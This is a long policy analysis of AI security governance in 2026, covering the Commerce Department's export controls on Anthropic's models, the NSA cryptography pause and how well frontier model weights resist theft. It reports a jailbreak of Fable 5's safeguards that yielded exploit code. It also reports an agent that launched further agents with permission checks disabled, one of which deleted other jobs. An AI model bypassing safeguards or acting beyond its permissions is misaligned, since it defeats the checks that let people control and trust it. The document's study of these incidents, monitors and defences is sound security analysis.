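The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories also promise to protect their models against "unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Their security must be designed to stop insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. Whether a developer must also plan for a leading intelligence service depends partly on whether it expects an attack from one.

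A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The drafters evidently accepted the sceptics' point that guarding weights is pointless once open-weight models have overtaken them. But the exemption depends on general capability, so it is unclear whether it would cover a model that trails an open-weight rival at most tasks and still writes better exploits.

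California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which must explain how they secure "unreleased model weights" against transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law counts a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

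SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and used it for espionage, though this is the kind of theft that matters most to the strategic argument.

### An order about hacking

Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, is the first of these documents to use hacking ability as the test for whether a model is covered. Agencies must create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not be covered. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

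The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as framing AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", though the order never uses the phrase "strategic asset". The order's statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no later section directs anyone to secure a developer's weights. Its requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's early access, so they guard against leaks through the government, not through the developer.

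Most of the order's section on frontier models concerns that access. Developers may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The period was reportedly 90 days before companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two of them.

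### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities as a result and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

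At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that it required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination or any foreign person, wherever that person was. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026).

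The letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice that tells one company it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown identifies its two legal grounds:

1. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. An export regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

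An expert cited by Freifeld and Shepardson in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the department had never used the first power before. The second is the closest these documents come to the strategic argument, because the harm it describes is a rival state's intelligence service obtaining the model.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

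Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that in a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had evaluated the "diversion risks" and kept the right to change the list of approved institutions at any time.

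The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

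### Why the government acted

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) contrasts this account with Anthropic's reply that the bypass had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

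Anthropic later tested that reply on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic chose and ran those tests, but CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own specialists did not share its alarm about the safeguards.

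Officials may also have worried about who had access to Mythos. Semafor reports concern that Anthropic had given it to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. That would explain the letter's emphasis on foreign military intelligence better than a bypass that anyone could use. It would also explain why the restrictions covered Mythos 5, which Amazon's report was not about.

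Many people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic lay behind the government's June order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that singling out Anthropic was adding to this speculation.

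The grudge cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request on the day of the partial exemption. Chatham House adds that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A government that uses a model to attack its rivals has reason to fear that they will use it too. The grudge more plausibly explains why Anthropic got an order with penalties while OpenAI got a request.

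### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was new in two ways, according to Mayer Brown. It treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas the January 2025 rule had covered only weights. It also treated access to a model over the internet as an export. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a cloud service is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant authority over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

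Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. But that regulation concerns particular countries, and nobody had used it before to require a licence for every foreigner.

The department's best answer may be that access gives away some of the technology, because customers can distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work. Under the same rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's compiled code is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that outputs useful for cyberattacks might themselves count as controlled technology, but the letter named the models, not any kind of output.

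Export law fits weights much better than it fits chat sessions, because someone who receives the weights receives the technology. But Rozenshtein points out that a control on a closed model's weights would not affect customers. It would mainly affect foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the safeguards. An order limited to weights would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would not have restricted the users who worried the government.

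Courts have had little chance to settle this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard and whether they had skipped the consultation that the 2018 act requires.

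### What defenders lost

By the Sunday after the order, more than 80 security specialists had signed an open letter against it, and by Tuesday nearly 150 had. They wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders" while China was only months behind. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

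The immediate damage was probably modest. The general public lost Fable 5 for 19 days, some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, and everyone could still use Opus 4.8. The signatories themselves argued that older models could reproduce what had alarmed the government. Foreign defenders had stronger grounds for complaint. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. The June letter also worked against Executive Order 14409, in which the president had just told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models.

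Stamos's worry about precedent is the more serious one. Filters cannot easily distinguish defensive work from attacks, so a developer that expects the government to shut down a model over one bypass will set its filters to block both.

### A framework that nobody outside has seen

In early August, agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for, and the administration declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the threshold for a covered model is, or whether developers must secure the weights to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI waited until July for what Axios called a green light to release GPT-5.6 broadly.

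The Center for American Progress often criticizes the president, but later reporting supports its description. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and that the NSA examines them more closely than the public knows. Both sources describe a government that decides which models are released, though only VandeHei approves. Neither account suggests that the government checks the security of the weights as carefully.

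### The NSA and cryptographic research

From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked them to pause the work, a request the government never announced. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

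Anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, said all three companies had paused, although VandeHei was not sure all of them had. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules that would require government security clearances for staff doing sensitive cryptographic work, make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

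Of these proposals, only clearances bear directly on theft, since they might keep out a disloyal employee. The pause means there are fewer findings to steal, but the existing weights can still be stolen. A spy who copied them could continue the research that the Americans had stopped, so the pause makes guarding the weights more important.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how companies handle such work. Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. By those figures, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead. The lost time would matter less if Chinese developers are not working on the same problems,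 but outsiders do not know whether they are.

Under the proposed rules, the government could also classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and forbid them to read it.

| Document | Does it name hacking ability as a reason? | Does it protect weights from theft? | Does it restrict release or access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked) | Yes, as one of three examples | Companies had to report their security | No |
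| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes, for testing models | Promised government help against foreign spies, without a standard | No, testing was voluntary |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (not enforced) | Yes, among several dangers | Only indirectly, by limiting where owners could send weights | Restricted exports of closed weights |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes, among several dangers | Told agencies to work with developers, without a standard | No, it encouraged open weights |
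| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes, as one of four risks | Yes, for companies that sign, until a better open-weight model exists | Signatories must keep risks acceptable |
| California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Yes, for autonomous attacks causing mass harm | Developers must publish how they secure weights | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Yes, as the sole test for covered models | A policy aim, with no duty on developers | Early government access, officially voluntary |
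| Commerce Department letter, 12 June 2026 (withdrawn) | Not explicitly: it cited foreign military intelligence | No | Yes, for every foreign person |
| Framework of August 2026 (unpublished) | Presumably, since the June order required it | Unknown | Officially voluntary |
| NSA request and proposed rules, autumn 2026 | Yes, for breaking encryption | Only through staff clearances, if adopted | Paused research, and would limit what customers can do |

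## How well the weights are guarded

The US government has set no security standard for model weights, so their protection has depended mostly on what the companies chose to do. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic placed both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot count on stopping a skilled intelligence service.

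### The rating and Anthropic's own account

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair as to the exact rating, since outsiders cannot check whether a safeguard works as described. The two sources were also anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the story. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

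According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) described sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks as "out of scope" for the company's safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

In its February risk report, Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. It defined sophisticated insiders as anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees, presumably including some with that kind of access, so "just below SL3" looks about right by Anthropic's own description. The excluded attackers would still meet some resistance, because a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights.

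The February report lists ten such controls. Many are ordinary good practice, such as hardware login keys and requiring powerful accounts to log in again every hour. Others are aimed specifically at weight theft, including limits on how fast data can leave and blocks on saving weights to outside storage. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August version also lists ten controls but blacks out caveats on six of them without identifying which.

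The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner and consists mainly of the newspaper's sources and Rosen's judgement. OpenAI told the Financial Times in November that it treats protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

### The record of theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and nobody has publicly confirmed one in the year since. The best-documented near miss came in April 2026, when a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though they took no weights. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

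There are also signs that people are trying to infiltrate AI companies. Before it went public in November, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. Some of these applicants may have wanted only a salary. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. The owner of copied weights still has the original, so nothing goes missing. Theft by copying can continue for years, and Peter Williams stole exploits from Trenchant over about three years. A developer that did discover a theft might not have to report it, and an intelligence service that stole weights would not announce it.

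The performance of Chinese models is better evidence. Kimi K3 failed to complete any Chrome exploit in July's government tests, which suggests that Moonshot, at least, did not have the weights of a leading American model. But a spy agency that had stolen them might not have shared them with a company.

### What SL4 and SL5 would involve

Rosen recommends that the companies improve their security by isolating their systems from outside networks, controlling their suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

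A company that sells access to its models over the internet cannot easily isolate their weights. In February Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the security of the model's weights probably depended partly on those companies' security. Withholding a model from customers does not necessarily protect its weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so the servers that run Fable 5 for the public also hold the weights a thief would need to run Mythos 5.

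An unreleased model is easier to isolate. Anthropic plans to use its Model 2, which it describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and criticises the company for still not planning its defences around state attackers.

Governments already run some models on isolated networks. Anthropic's February report describes a version of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, available only to people with security clearances. But the most capable model there was based on Sonnet 4.5, which was no longer Anthropic's best. Using a finished model on a closed network is also much simpler than training one there, because researchers training a model constantly bring in new data and software and run experiments.

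A developer can partly isolate a model that it sells by limiting how fast data leaves the servers, because text takes up far less space than weights. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, and a token of English text takes up about four bytes. A group of servers limited to sending one megabyte a second could still deliver 250,000 tokens a second to customers, but a thief using the whole connection would need 16 days to copy weights of that size. At a tenth of that speed, copying would take 162 days, and an open-weight model might well have caught up by then. The limit would not stop a thief who carried out a storage drive.

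The other measures deal with that kind of theft. The developer would allow fewer people into the data centre and vet them more thoroughly. Trusted hardware would keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip doing the calculations, so a stolen drive would be useless. The developer would also have to make sure nobody had tampered with the chips before delivery, which is hard when the parts come from many suppliers in several countries.

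Members of RAND's team proposed a national programme that would spend two to three years developing the tools for SL5. The effect on research speed is harder to estimate. Rosen warned that stronger security could slow model development, but gave no figure in the published accounts.

Suppose security slowed a developer by 10%. It would lose 1.2 months of progress a year compared with rivals that had not slowed down. If it were six months ahead, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the measures would save more time than they cost only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points:

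break-even cut in risk = 1.2 months ÷ 6 months = 20%

This calculation leaves out the damage a thief could do with the model, which is a reason for stronger security. It also counts the lead as permanently lost, although the developer's next model might restore it. Still, it helps explain why a company might hesitate, particularly if its American competitors did not have to take the same measures.

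### What only a state can add

The companies have been hiring people who did security work for the government. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff.

These people bring experience but not current intelligence from the agencies. An agency that intercepts a foreign service's messages might learn that the service plans to approach a particular engineer or has found a way into a supplier's equipment. Rosen therefore wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialised help. Some employees would need clearances to receive the assessments.

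Clearances would also allow more thorough checks on staff, because the government can search classified records for links to a foreign intelligence service and a company cannot. But a developer could lose some of its best foreign researchers unless only the few people with access to the weights needed a clearance.

The state can also investigate spies, arrest them and threaten the governments that send them. A company can do little more than dismiss and sue a disloyal employee, whereas a court sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison. Deterring another government is harder, because Washington would have to detect the theft and be confident who was behind it before it could respond, and by then the thief would already have the model. The threat might still discourage a second attempt.

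Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks AI companies spend too little on security given what they say about the risks. She told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule that applied to all American developers would also prevent any of them from losing ground to the others by complying, though they might all lose some to China.

The thefts of tools from the NSA and Trenchant showed that state help has limits, although those tools were far smaller than a frontier model and so easier to steal.

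### Can anyone reach SL5?

RAND's experts disagreed in 2024 about protecting model weights from the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic's plans suggest that this is still an open research problem. The company has promised "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious and perhaps unconventional projects to resist such attackers. So far, thezvi sees only marginal progress on the set of promises that includes this one.

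Much of the disagreement is about whether layers of defence fail independently. Suppose each of the independent layers RAND calls for stops half the attacks that reach it.

| Independent layers | Chance that one attack succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 25% | 94% |
| 4 (SL4) | 6% | 48% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.4% | 4% |

On these assumptions, eight mediocre layers would give very good protection. A pessimist would reply that the layers are never fully independent, since one administrator may control several of them, or they may all run on chips from the same maker. A leading state would look for such a shared weakness, and finding one that defeated six of the eight layers would raise its chance of success in a single attack from 0.4% to 25%.

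It would also be hard to know whether a company had reached SL5. Testers can show that a system falls short by breaking into it, but if they fail, a foreign intelligence service with more time, money and willingness to bribe people might still get in. RAND's cautious wording about SL5 allows for this.

### Models that steal and models that guard

AI models make weights harder to guard, because a state could use an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 to help it steal a better one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) argues that AI is more dangerous for speeding up whole campaigns than for producing exploits at scale. Stealing weights is such a campaign, in which a spy has to study the company, get in, find the files and move terabytes out unnoticed.

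Anthropic expects attackers' skills to improve faster than its defences. The summary of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives two other reasons why theft will become harder to stop. The company keeps adding data centres run by providers with uneven security. Tighter customer checks and defences against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

A developer's own agents are a second danger, because they work inside the network that outsiders are trying to enter. The same summary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. It started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and nobody was monitoring any of them. Anthropic noticed only when one of them deleted many other jobs, apparently by mistake. No weights left the company, but a spy who had taken control of such an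 agent would have been very well placed to steal them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* also reports that Claude models entered three organisations' real systems during testing.

A developer usually has its newest model before anyone else, so it can search its own systems for flaws with a better tool than a thief has. Anthropic could use Model 2 for this while attackers had only GLM-5.3. If a thief copied Model 2, Anthropic would lose that advantage until it built a better model. Even with the better model, a developer has to rely on other companies to fix flaws in the software it buys, which can take months.

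Models can also be used to detect intruders and disloyal staff. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or agents. Its existing monitors, which look for misbehaviour by its own agents, show how hard this is. According to thezvi, a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. People then review about 50 of the remaining alarms a week. As of the August report, the monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on the most sensitive clusters.
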